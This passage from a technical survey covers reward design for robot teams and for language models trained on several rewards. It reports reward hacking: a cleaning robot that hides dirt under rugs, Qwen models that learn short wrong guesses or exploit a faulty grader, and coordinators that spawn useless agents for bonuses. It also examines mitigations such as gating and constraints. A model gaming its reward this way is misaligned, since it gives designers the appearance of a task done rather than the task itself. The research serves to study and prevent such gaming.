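*Trajectory First* (2025) supports the explanation based on early failure. When the researchers sharply raised the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button, an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. Their own method first searches for good movements, then starts training from them. Under the same penalty, all of its policies pressed the button.

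If a robot loses reward at every step and a collision ends the episode, a collision penalty that is too low can teach the robot to crash early. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 per step and an episode can last 200 steps. A robot that doesn't know how to reach its goal loses 20 by continuing to the end, but only about 5 by crashing at once if the collision penalty is 5. This incentive may explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm lost reward at every step based on its distance from the goal. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding every time. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision.

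Ending the episode at a collision can deter crashes or encourage them. A racing drone that crashes loses future rewards that would have been mostly positive, while a robot arm that receives only deductions avoids further ones by crashing. Ending every episode at the first collision also limits a robot's practice in difficult places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let a simulated robot collide a few times before resetting the whole environment, so that it could retry those places. It learned faster early in training, most consistently when few collisions were allowed.

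The penalty for waiting also matters when robots have to let each other pass. *PRIMAL* (2018), a method for guiding many robots across a grid, penalised standing still slightly more than moving, to encourage exploration. *ALPHA* (2023) penalised both equally, because its maps had narrow doors and corridors where robots that move needlessly block each other. It added a penalty for standing in other robots' way, which grew with the number of robots blocked. It also removed the reward for arriving, because that reward might lead robots to make bad decisions.

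### A factory that added penalties gradually

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) studied this conflict in a simulated factory. Up to eight agents carried items between machines on a 5 × 5 grid where most cells could hold only one agent. An agent earned 1 for each finished processing task and lost 0.1 per step. It also lost 0.2 for using a machine, 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for moving during an emergency stop.

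The full set of penalties reduced violations with both four and eight agents, but slowed the work only with eight. The emergency stop created a sharper conflict, because agents could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six agents trained with every penalty from the start learned to obey the signal but did not finish their items within the 50-step limit.

The remedy was to teach the basic task first. For about half of the 5,000 training episodes, the agents trained with only the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty. The researchers then added the other penalties and increased the agents' exploration again. These agents obeyed the emergency signal and finished in time. Each result is an average over ten training runs. However, the results depend on when the penalties are added, and adding them gradually worked less well for eight agents trained with two methods that learn from a shared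 team reward.

Ritz and colleagues wrote the whole reward, including the task reward, as changes in a potential. In the emergency test, they also used a discount factor of 1 and set the potential to zero at the end, as the theory of potential-based shaping requires. Taken literally, this makes every policy's return zero, because the last step cancels everything the agent has earned or lost. The agents did learn, so this cancellation probably had little or no effect on their training.

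### Adding terms one at a time

The effect of a safety penalty can be difficult to isolate, as an ablation from January 2026 illustrates. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues trained two simulated drones and a ground robot to find three targets in a 10-metre square. They added four terms in turn and tested each version in 200 environments for 100 steps.

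| Terms in the reward | What the team learned |
|---|---|
| Change in distance to the nearest target | Almost no progress |
| + 10 for reaching a target | Usually found one or two targets, with varying success |
| + a penalty of 8 for a collision | Similar, with clearer division of roles |
| + a reward for sending dissimilar messages | Usually one or two targets, with the work shared more evenly |

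The weak result for the distance term may be due to a sign error. The published formula subtracts the previous distance from the current one and gives the result a positive weight, so it rewards moving away from the target. If the code did the same, the first version trained agents to avoid targets. Even with the sign corrected, an agent would often have had no way to tell which direction would be rewarded, because it could sense targets only within 1.5 or 3 metres.

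The collision penalty changed the learning curve very little, but this does not show whether penalties work. In all four versions, a safety filter scaled down any action that it predicted would lead to a collision, to zero if necessary. The agents may therefore have had few collisions to learn from, though Calzolari and colleagues do not report collision counts.

The fourth version earned the highest reward in training, but part of that reward came from the new term. With three agents and a weight of 0.1, an agent can earn up to 0.2 per step for sending messages unlike its teammates', or 20 over 100 steps. That is as much as it earns for reaching two targets, so reward totals are not comparable between versions.

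A designer can leave out the collision penalty if a filter prevents collisions. *GAMBIT* (2026), which plans paths for many robots, omits the penalty because it can weaken the signal that leads robots to their goals, and uses an algorithm to block collisions instead.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how many crashes are acceptable than what a crash should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning takes such a limit directly. It gives collisions a separate cost, with an expected total J_C, and maximises the expected return from the task, J_R, subject to a limit d:

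$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A common way to solve this is to subtract λ(J_C − d) from the task return, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier sets the penalty for crashing and adjusts automatically. If the limit is 5 crashes per 100 races, the team crashes in 25 of every 100, and the step size η is 10, the multiplier rises by 10 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 2 after each round. If the crash rate later falls to 3%, the multiplier drops by 0.2 per round. AdaFair-MARL adjusted its fairness penalty in a similar way. The section on language models describes constraints in their training.

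The limit applies to an average, so a team that satisfies it may still crash in 5 of every 100 races. Discounting can weaken the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash on step 300 adds only 0.05 to the discounted cost, compared with 1 for a crash at the start.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a cost term meant to prevent reward hacking by a single agent. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid could carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time, or cover them with rugs. The training reward came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under a rug. Trained on this reward, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

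Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece covered and 1 for dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. In this environment, the number of pieces that disappear from the sensor's view always equals the number delivered plus this cost. A hard limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that the robot delivered all but at most K of the pieces it appeared to have cleaned.

However, the experiment kept the multiplier at 2, which makes it an ordinary penalty rather than a hard limit. Covering a piece now earned a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, and the trained robot covered none and delivered two. Osei writes that it also abandoned no dirt, but the reported cost was 1, so it was still carrying a piece at the end. Discounting may have contributed, because the robot gained 1 when it picked up a piece but received the penalty of 2 only on the last step. With the discount factor of 0.95, that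 penalty was worth less than the gain if the pickup was at least 14 steps earlier.

Besides the penalty, the second robot's training included demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch and which the first robot never received. It also lasted 800 episodes instead of 500. The demonstrations were probably essential, because in an earlier version the program gradually overwrote them and the number of deliveries fell back towards that of the first robot. A designer would also have to know in advance how a robot might cheat, since the penalty covers only the two methods Osei had identified.

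### What constrained multi-agent methods guarantee

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended constrained learning to teams that share a reward, with separate cost limits for each agent. Their method, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for a small change to its policy that raises the team's reward while keeping its own estimated costs within their limits. Gu and colleagues proved that, in the idealised version of the method, the team's return never falls and every policy in the sequence meets the limits.

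That guarantee can hold only if the first policy meets the limits, but the experiments began with unsafe policies. The practical version also estimates costs from samples, replaces them with a linear approximation and controls how much a policy changes on average instead of in every state. An update can therefore break a limit, and the agent's next update is then used only to reduce cost.

The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses multipliers and is simpler to run. In tests by Gu and colleagues, each agent controlled part of a simulated robot, and together they had to move it without touching unsafe areas. Both methods quickly reduced safety costs to almost zero, and MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO. However, MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multipliers in a fixed number of steps, which may be too few early in training, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022)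 notes that it does not guarantee that hard safety constraints are met.

A limit shared by the whole team is harder to enforce, because the agents do not know who caused a violation. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a load past an obstacle. One should push sideways while the others continue forward. If all three receive the same blame for a collision, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL uses a differentiable simulation to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and divides the blame accordingly. These are the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

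| Method | Reached the goal | No contact with the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MACPO neither completed the task nor satisfied the constraint, and MAPPO-Lagrangian succeeded safely no more often than unconstrained MAPPO. SafeDiSTL did much better, but its rate of safe success fell to 3.5% with three obstacles. When four agents had to stay within communication range on the way to a goal, SafeDiSTL kept them connected for the whole episode in only 55% of episodes, slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but SafeDiSTL still had the highest rate of safe success, at 44%.

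SafeDiSTL's cost has two gaps. It penalises the team only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode, so shallower collisions after a deep one add nothing to the cost. It also measures how strongly a robot influenced a violation but not in which direction, so a robot that pushed the load away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushed it closer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the second gap and note that practical updates do not guarantee that every episode meets the constraint.

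In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two four-legged robots to carry a load together. They divided the limit on safety costs between the robots, rather than dividing the blame. The robot with the larger share can make larger changes to its policy and may take the lead, while the other stays cautious. Their program searches for the best division but judges each one by a weighted sum of reward and cost, so the designer still has to decide how heavily to weight cost against reward.

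### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Sometimes no value of the crash penalty, C, produces the balance a designer wants. Suppose a racing team can learn only three policies.

| Policy | Task reward | Crash rate | Score, C = 50 | Score, C = 100 | Score, C = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Balanced | 70 | 20% | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Aggressive | 100 | 40% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

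The aggressive policy scores highest when C is below 100, and the cautious policy when C is above 100. At exactly 100 they tie, and the balanced policy is 10 points behind. The balanced policy lies below the straight line between the other two, so no penalty makes it the best, even though neither of the others beats it on both reward and safety. Halfway along that line, at a crash rate of 20%, the task reward is 80. If the balanced policy earned 85, it would be the best choice for any penalty between 75 and 125.

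A Lagrange multiplier does not solve this problem, because at any moment the agents are still maximising a weighted sum. With a crash-rate limit of 20%, the multiplier would rise past 100 until the team became cautious, then fall until it became aggressive again. The crash rate could average 20% over time, but the final policy might be either extreme.

Choosing between the two extremes at random before each race would earn 80 on average and meet the limit, which is better than the balanced policy if only averages matter. But the crash rate would be 40% in half of the races. The drones would also have to make the same choice. If two drones chose independently, one would be aggressive and the other cautious in half of the races, and that combination might be worse than either policy. A shared random number at the start would solve this, as long as the drones can receive it.

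A designer who wants the balanced policy in every race needs a different aggregation rule, such as penalising only the part of the crash rate above 20%. With a penalty of 200 on that excess, the aggressive policy scores 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60, the cautious policy scores 60 and the balanced policy scores 70. The program has to calculate this penalty from the crash rate over many races, because a single race either has a crash or doesn't.

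## Language models trained on several rewards at once

A language model that solves maths problems may earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. A model trained on the sum of these rewards can learn to give short wrong answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls correctness the primary reward and brevity the auxiliary one. Brevity is a goal term, but the designer values it only in correct answers, while the sum rewards it in wrong answers too.

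### How group-relative training works

Many language models train by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, typically eight.
2. A program adds up the rewards for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
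4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The whole answer counts as one action, so there is no discounting. Suppose a group contains four answers.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
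| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The long correct answer and the short wrong one have the same advantage, so training on this group does not favor the correct one. Over many groups, the model shifts towards whichever reward it can obtain more reliably.

### An easy reward against a hard one

Li and colleagues studied this drift in a model with three actions. One action earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it also earns the primary reward. The primary action earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ. The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

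| | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Primary reward only | 0% | 81% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Expected sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The auxiliary action's expected sum is 0.09 higher than the primary action's, although it earns the primary reward only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the primary action. The 0.09 difference equals (1 − η)(1 − ρ), the probability that the primary action earns nothing.

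The theorem covers every symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total if the two rewards swap places. The rule must also pay more for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, whatever the model preferred at the start. The proof has three main steps:

- An answer's advantage never falls when its own reward rises. The auxiliary action earns at least as much as the primary action in every matched case, and more when the primary action fails, so its average advantage is always higher.
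- Advantages within a group add up to zero. The useless action therefore has a negative average advantage, and it dies out.
- Once only two actions remain, the auxiliary action has a positive average advantage and the primary action a negative one, so the auxiliary action takes over.

The auxiliary action can be slow to take over. In one calculation, the model started with probabilities of 45% for the primary action, 5% for the auxiliary action and 50% for the useless one. The primary action became more likely at first, and a designer who stopped early would have seen only this improvement. The auxiliary action needed 10,235 updates to reach 99%.

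Whether this outcome is reward hacking depends on the intended goal, as with any hackable pair. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the primary action is worth 0.83 and the auxiliary action 0.19. If the designer values them equally, the auxiliary action is better. The theorem also tracks average updates rather than random samples, and its setup has no action that reliably earns both rewards. A language model that could learn to write short, correct answers might earn a sum close to 2, more than either action here.

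### What models learned from the sum

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on hard maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. One auxiliary reward was given for answers under 200 tokens. Another imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

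| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 1% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 4% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4% |
| Paid only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
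| Auxiliary paid only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4% |

When trained on the sum of the rewards, the model learned to skip the reasoning and guess a number. Its pass@4 of 0.220 is still well above the untrained model's, probably because the untrained model often ran out of tokens before finishing. We can see how much the brevity reward lowered pass@4 only by comparing this result with training on correctness alone.

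When Qwen3-4B received an extra reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, it wrote fast but incorrect programs, and its pass@4 fell to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, was trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a reward for negative answers. For most of the run, it was about as accurate as with correctness-only training, but its accuracy then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for correctness alone.

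In the two-action example, any auxiliary weight below 0.9 times the primary weight makes the primary action better on average, but GRPO can cancel the effect of lowering the weight. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is short. If brevity is worth 1, the short answer has an advantage of √7, or 2.65. If brevity is worth 0.001, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantage is still 2.65. The weight therefore matters only in groups where some answers earn the primary reward. With ρ at 0.3 and a start that favoured the auxiliary action, Li and colleagues found no safe weight down to a thousandth of the primary one. In the experiments, a weight of 0.1 prevented the takeover by negative answers in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

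*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) warns of a similar collapse when designers add frequent rewards for accurate predictions to a task reward that varies little within a group. If such rewards are unavoidable, it advises subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO, which does this, on the sum of correctness and each auxiliary reward, but both Qwen models still collapsed in both maths settings. Removing the division lets the reward weights affect training again, but the same action still has the higher expected sum.

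### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The last row of the table uses gating, which makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the method of Li and colleagues, combines two rewards as

$$R = R_P \,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where λ sets how much brevity adds to a correct answer. The experiments used λ = 1.

| Outcome | Sum | Both required | Gated |
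|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the worked example, the auxiliary action now has an expected reward of 0.10 and the primary action 0.505. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO then converges to the primary action for any positive λ, if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. Requiring both successes also removes the reward for short wrong answers, but it gives no reward for long correct answers. The two actions then have the same expected reward, 0.10, and guessing may be the quickest way for a model that rarely writes short correct answers to get any reward.

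Gating made Qwen3-4B's answers 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The loss was larger for two Llama models, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 66% and 63%. A method that set a minimum rate of short answers also kept both Llama models' accuracy above 60%, so gating had little or no advantage for those models.

TAG can also choose which reward to treat as primary. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model's behaviour least, because shortcuts tend to produce answers very unlike the model's original ones. TAG picked correctness in every test, but a small change in behaviour does not prove that a reward matches the designer's goal. A designer who already knows which reward matters most can skip this step.

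Other researchers have used similar conditions. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that a model may favour a much easier reward whatever its weight, and recommend paying it only when the harder one reaches a threshold. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proposes rewarding brevity only in correct answers, because penalties for length can make both length and accuracy collapse. For a search agent, *What Broke & Why* (2026) used

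$$R = F + F \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F) \cdot (\text{auxiliary terms})$$

where F scores the answer from 0 to 1. The factor F closes the gate on wrong answers, since the sigmoid alone would leave it half open at F = 0. The auxiliary terms include penalties, which creates a risk. If they add up to less than −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than the 0 for a wrong one, so the designer also has to limit the size of the penalties.

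Gating works only when one reward clearly takes priority and is sound. It also defeats the purpose of guidance terms, because the agent would receive them only after it had succeeded.

### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to a different cause, the scale of the rewards. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly optimizes the second. MO-GRPO calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages, which makes both correlations 0.71.

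This helped in translation, where one reward measured accuracy and the other readability. A Llama model trained by GRPO to translate into easily readable Japanese wrote simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of outputs not in Chinese was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Repairing the readability reward with a large penalty for other languages worked better than normalising it, cutting the GRPO figure to 1.2%. Combining the penalty with normalisation lowered it to 0.6%.

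Normalising each reward separately doesn't solve the problem in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where both rewards are 0 or 1 and differ mainly in difficulty. It can even favour a rare shortcut. Suppose a group has six long correct answers, one long wrong answer and one short wrong answer. The short wrong answer gains 2.65 for being the only short one and loses 1.73 for being wrong, for a total of 0.91, while each correct answer gets only 0.20. Under plain GRPO, the correct answers and the short wrong one would all get 0.38.

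The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO. In calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can keep choosing the primary action if η is above about 0.18, but it may still choose the auxiliary action from a less favourable start. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one objective matters more than another, and suggest adding weights after normalisation.

### A wrong optimum or a trap

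Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, but explain it differently. They trained Qwen3-4B on equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. They argue that a correct, well-formatted, short answer would still score highest, but that the model learns the easy parts first. Correct answers then become too rare in its samples for it to learn much from them, so they think training gets stuck before it reaches a good policy. Li and colleagues, by contrast, describe a reward whose best policy is itself wrong.

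The results give some support to both explanations. In the brevity test, 20.7% of single answers from the model trained on the sum were correct and all were short, for a total of 1.21. The gated model scored 1.14, with 43.8% correct and 70.5% short. The model trained on the sum therefore scored higher on that sum by guessing, as the theorem would suggest. But a comparison method in the same study, which used a Lagrange multiplier to require that at least half of the answers be short, points to a trap. Once the answers met that requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. The model still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222, far below the 0.634 that the same correctness reward produced from the original starting point.

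Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps changing the rewards' weights. A reward gains weight if its average is below the others', if it varies a lot or if it has stopped improving. The table gives averages over three sets of maths problems.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
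| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight for rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The third row beats equal weights on all three measures, so training with equal weights missed a policy that was better even under equal weights. AMRP has the highest accuracy but a lower average than equal weights, so it changed the balance between the objectives as well as freeing the model from a suboptimal policy.

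The two studies also got different results from normalising. Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO, which normalises each reward as MO-GRPO does and then rescales the result over the whole batch. With equal weights, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52.5%. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 3,000 tokens, so a correct answer could more easily earn the other rewards too. That corresponds to a higher η, where normalising is more likely to protect the primary action.

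Neither study tested the other's remedy. Using AMRP doesn't require knowing which reward matters most, but this could be a weakness if the lagging reward is faulty. Before training, only 0.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers were negative and about 5% were correct, so AMRP might have started by giving more weight to the faulty reward for negative answers.

### Agents that investigate network alerts

Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (*I2C-GRPO*, 2026) used a team of four language-model agents to decide whether alerts about network traffic are malicious. One agent gathers the initial evidence, the Triage Agent asks questions or proposes a verdict, a third agent looks up the answers, and a Critique Agent accepts the verdict or sends the case back. They trained only the Triage Agent, which is based on Qwen3-4B, using a reward with three terms.

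| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Insight | Up to 1 for targeting important findings on a checklist |
| Format | 0.05 for a properly structured output |
| Question | 0.20 for asking an investigative question |

Stronger models proposed next steps for 1,536 points in recorded investigations, and other models ranked the findings those steps were meant to uncover. The top finding counts most, so on a checklist of three, the findings are worth 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07 in order of rank.

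The reward gives no credit for a correct verdict or for stopping. Training scores a single action at each recorded point without continuing the investigation. A question about the top finding earns 0.89, while a verdict that states the same finding earns 0.69, even if the team already has enough evidence. The agent could also earn insight rewards for unsupported claims, and it is not penalized for listing irrelevant findings. As written, the reward encourages the agent to keep asking questions, and the full workflow sets no limit on the number of steps.

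The researchers then ran complete investigations. F1 combines the share of flagged alerts that are malicious with the share of malicious alerts that the team flags, and a perfect score is 1. The table covers two of the five test sets, with scores averaged over three runs. DDoS attacks flood a service with traffic, and infiltration means breaking into a network.

| Version | DDoS: F1 | DDoS: steps | Infiltration: F1 | Infiltration: steps |
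|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, full workflow | 0.236 | 1.97 | 0.175 | 2.20 |
| Immediate verdict from the alert | 0.663 | 1.00 | 0.515 | 1.00 |
| All three terms, full workflow | 0.869 | 3.70 | 0.731 | 3.90 |
| Without the question reward | 0.769 | 3.10 | 0.610 | 3.20 |
| Without the insight reward | 0.308 | 4.47 | 0.244 | 4.67 |

The trained agent did not keep asking questions indefinitely. The Critique Agent can't be the reason, since it can prolong an investigation but can't end one until the Triage Agent proposes a verdict. The checklist probably favoured a verdict in some cases, because the stronger models could also propose ending the investigation. Training also lasted only one pass over the data, so the incentive to prolong investigations may exist but not have had time to dominate the agent's behaviour.

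With only the format and question rewards, the agent asked the most questions and wrongly flagged 44% of harmless alerts in the DDoS test. It was still slightly better than before training, so these easy rewards mainly failed to teach it the task, although the result resembles easy rewards dominating training. The question reward was useful alongside the insight reward, and removing it raised the false-alarm rate in the DDoS test from 3% to 10%. This auxiliary reward helped without being gated on a correct verdict. Such a gate would have required running each investigation to its end, which the method was designed to avoid.

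The full workflow beat an immediate verdict on all five test sets, but this comparison measures the combined effect of the questions and the Critique Agent, not the effect of the reward. The workflow still missed about a third of malicious alerts on infiltration. The researchers restarted any investigation that ended in an unreadable verdict, and they had no figures for how often this happened or how often the Critique Agent rejected a verdict, so the step counts may understate the work involved.

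Adding terms can cause other problems when language models delegate work to each other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a coordinator that can earn a bonus for parallel work by creating extra agents that do nothing useful. Kimi PARL, a training method for such coordinators, counters this by adding a reward for finishing and a measure of real parallel progress. The survey also describes methods that reward tool use only if the task later succeeds, which is a form of gating.

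### How much applies to robot teams

Most of this evidence comes from single models, and only one of the four agents in the alert workflow was trained, so applying the findings to robot teams is an inference. The comparison between 1.10 and 1.01 should carry over most easily because it depends only on expected rewards. A robot can face the same choice between a task it sometimes fails and a reward term it can always collect, as when robots loiter to even out their travel distances. The weights disappear because of how GRPO scales rewards within a group, so robots trained by other methods may not be affected.

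Gating would also work differently in a team. If the fairness reward required everyone to succeed, a robot could lose it through a teammate's failure. When ten robots each reach their goals 90% of the time, independently of one another, at least one fails in 65% of episodes, and the reward would be absent from all of those. Gating each robot's reward on its own success would avoid this, but fairness depends on the whole team.

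Collision penalties should not be gated on success. If they applied only in successful episodes, a robot that was likely to fail would lose no reward by crashing.

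## How to check a composite reward against the intended goal

Some of the faults in earlier sections, such as the bonus for standing beside the parcel, can be found with a few lines of arithmetic. A designer can therefore start checking before training any agents, when a mistake wastes minutes instead of days of computing.

### Sorting the terms

The designer first writes down how to measure the intended goal without using the reward. For a team of delivery robots, the measures might be parcels delivered, deliveries per robot, collisions and time taken. The designer then marks each reward term as a goal term or a guidance term.

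Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. At least 13 of the papers rewarded following rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which a car may need to do to keep away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 in detail, and none separated its guidance terms from the goal or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

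The list of measures also shows where terms are missing or overlap. A reward with no term for passenger comfort does not penalise hard braking, and a reward with separate terms for collisions and repair costs penalises damage to the car twice. Sorting the terms does not show whether their weights are right.

### Ranking a few episodes by hand

Suppose three robots have nine parcels to deliver, and the reward gives 1 per delivery and 10 for finishing all nine. It subtracts 5 for a collision and 5 times the coefficient of variation (CV) of the robots' delivery counts. The designer would rather the team stop early than collide, and ranks four imagined episodes before calculating their rewards.

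| Designer's ranking | Deliveries by each robot | Reward, collision penalty 5 | Reward, collision penalty 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finished fairly | 3, 3, 3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 2. Finished unfairly | 1, 3, 5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 3. Safe but unfinished | 2, 2, 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4. Finished with a crash | 3, 3, 3 | 14.0 | 4.0 |

With a penalty of 5, the crash scores higher than the unfinished episode. Any penalty above 13 corrects this. With a fairness weight above 23.9, the team would score higher by leaving three parcels undelivered than by delivering all nine unevenly.

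*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns such comparisons into a full procedure for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer breaks the task into objectives, chooses measurable terms that capture them, and answers questions about which of two outcomes is better. The answers narrow the range of acceptable weights until it is as small as the designer wants.

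A ranking covers only the episodes that somebody thought of. Suppose the program counts a delivery whenever a robot puts a parcel down. Three robots that each pick up and put down the same parcel ten times would score 30, more than any episode in the table. To find such cases, the designer can imagine, for each term, a team that maximizes that term while ignoring the task.

### How much risk the reward accepts

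A reward can rank all four episodes correctly and still encourage reckless risks. With the penalty of 15, a team that has made six deliveries can stop with a total of 6, or continue and end with 19 without a crash or 4 with one. Continuing has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 13/15, or about 87%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a penalty of 1,300.

Penalties of 15 and 1,300 put the four episodes in the same order, so the designer cannot use the ranking to tell the two penalties apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states the general principle that data about a reward are sufficient for a purpose only if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer for that purpose. For decisions under risk, the designer has to compare gambles as well as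 certain outcomes.

Knox and colleagues tested driving rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and seven of the nine rewards scored the crashing car higher.

They then calculated the probability of success, p, at which a reward is indifferent between staying parked and attempting the trip:

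$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose the reward is 10 for a successful trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then p, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected reward, is 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. On 10-kilometre trips, that is about one collision every 55 km, counting a crashed trip as half the distance.

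None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A realistic penalty might teach an unskilled car never to move, so Knox and colleagues say the designer can start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The lower weight is temporary guidance, and the final reward still reflects the right attitude to risk. But the test depends on the designer choosing the right outcomes to compare, and it would miss a robot that avoids crashes by blocking everyone else.

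### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a single number for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking. The trajectory alignment coefficient takes pairs of episodes and counts those that the person and the reward put in the same order (P) and in the opposite order (Q):

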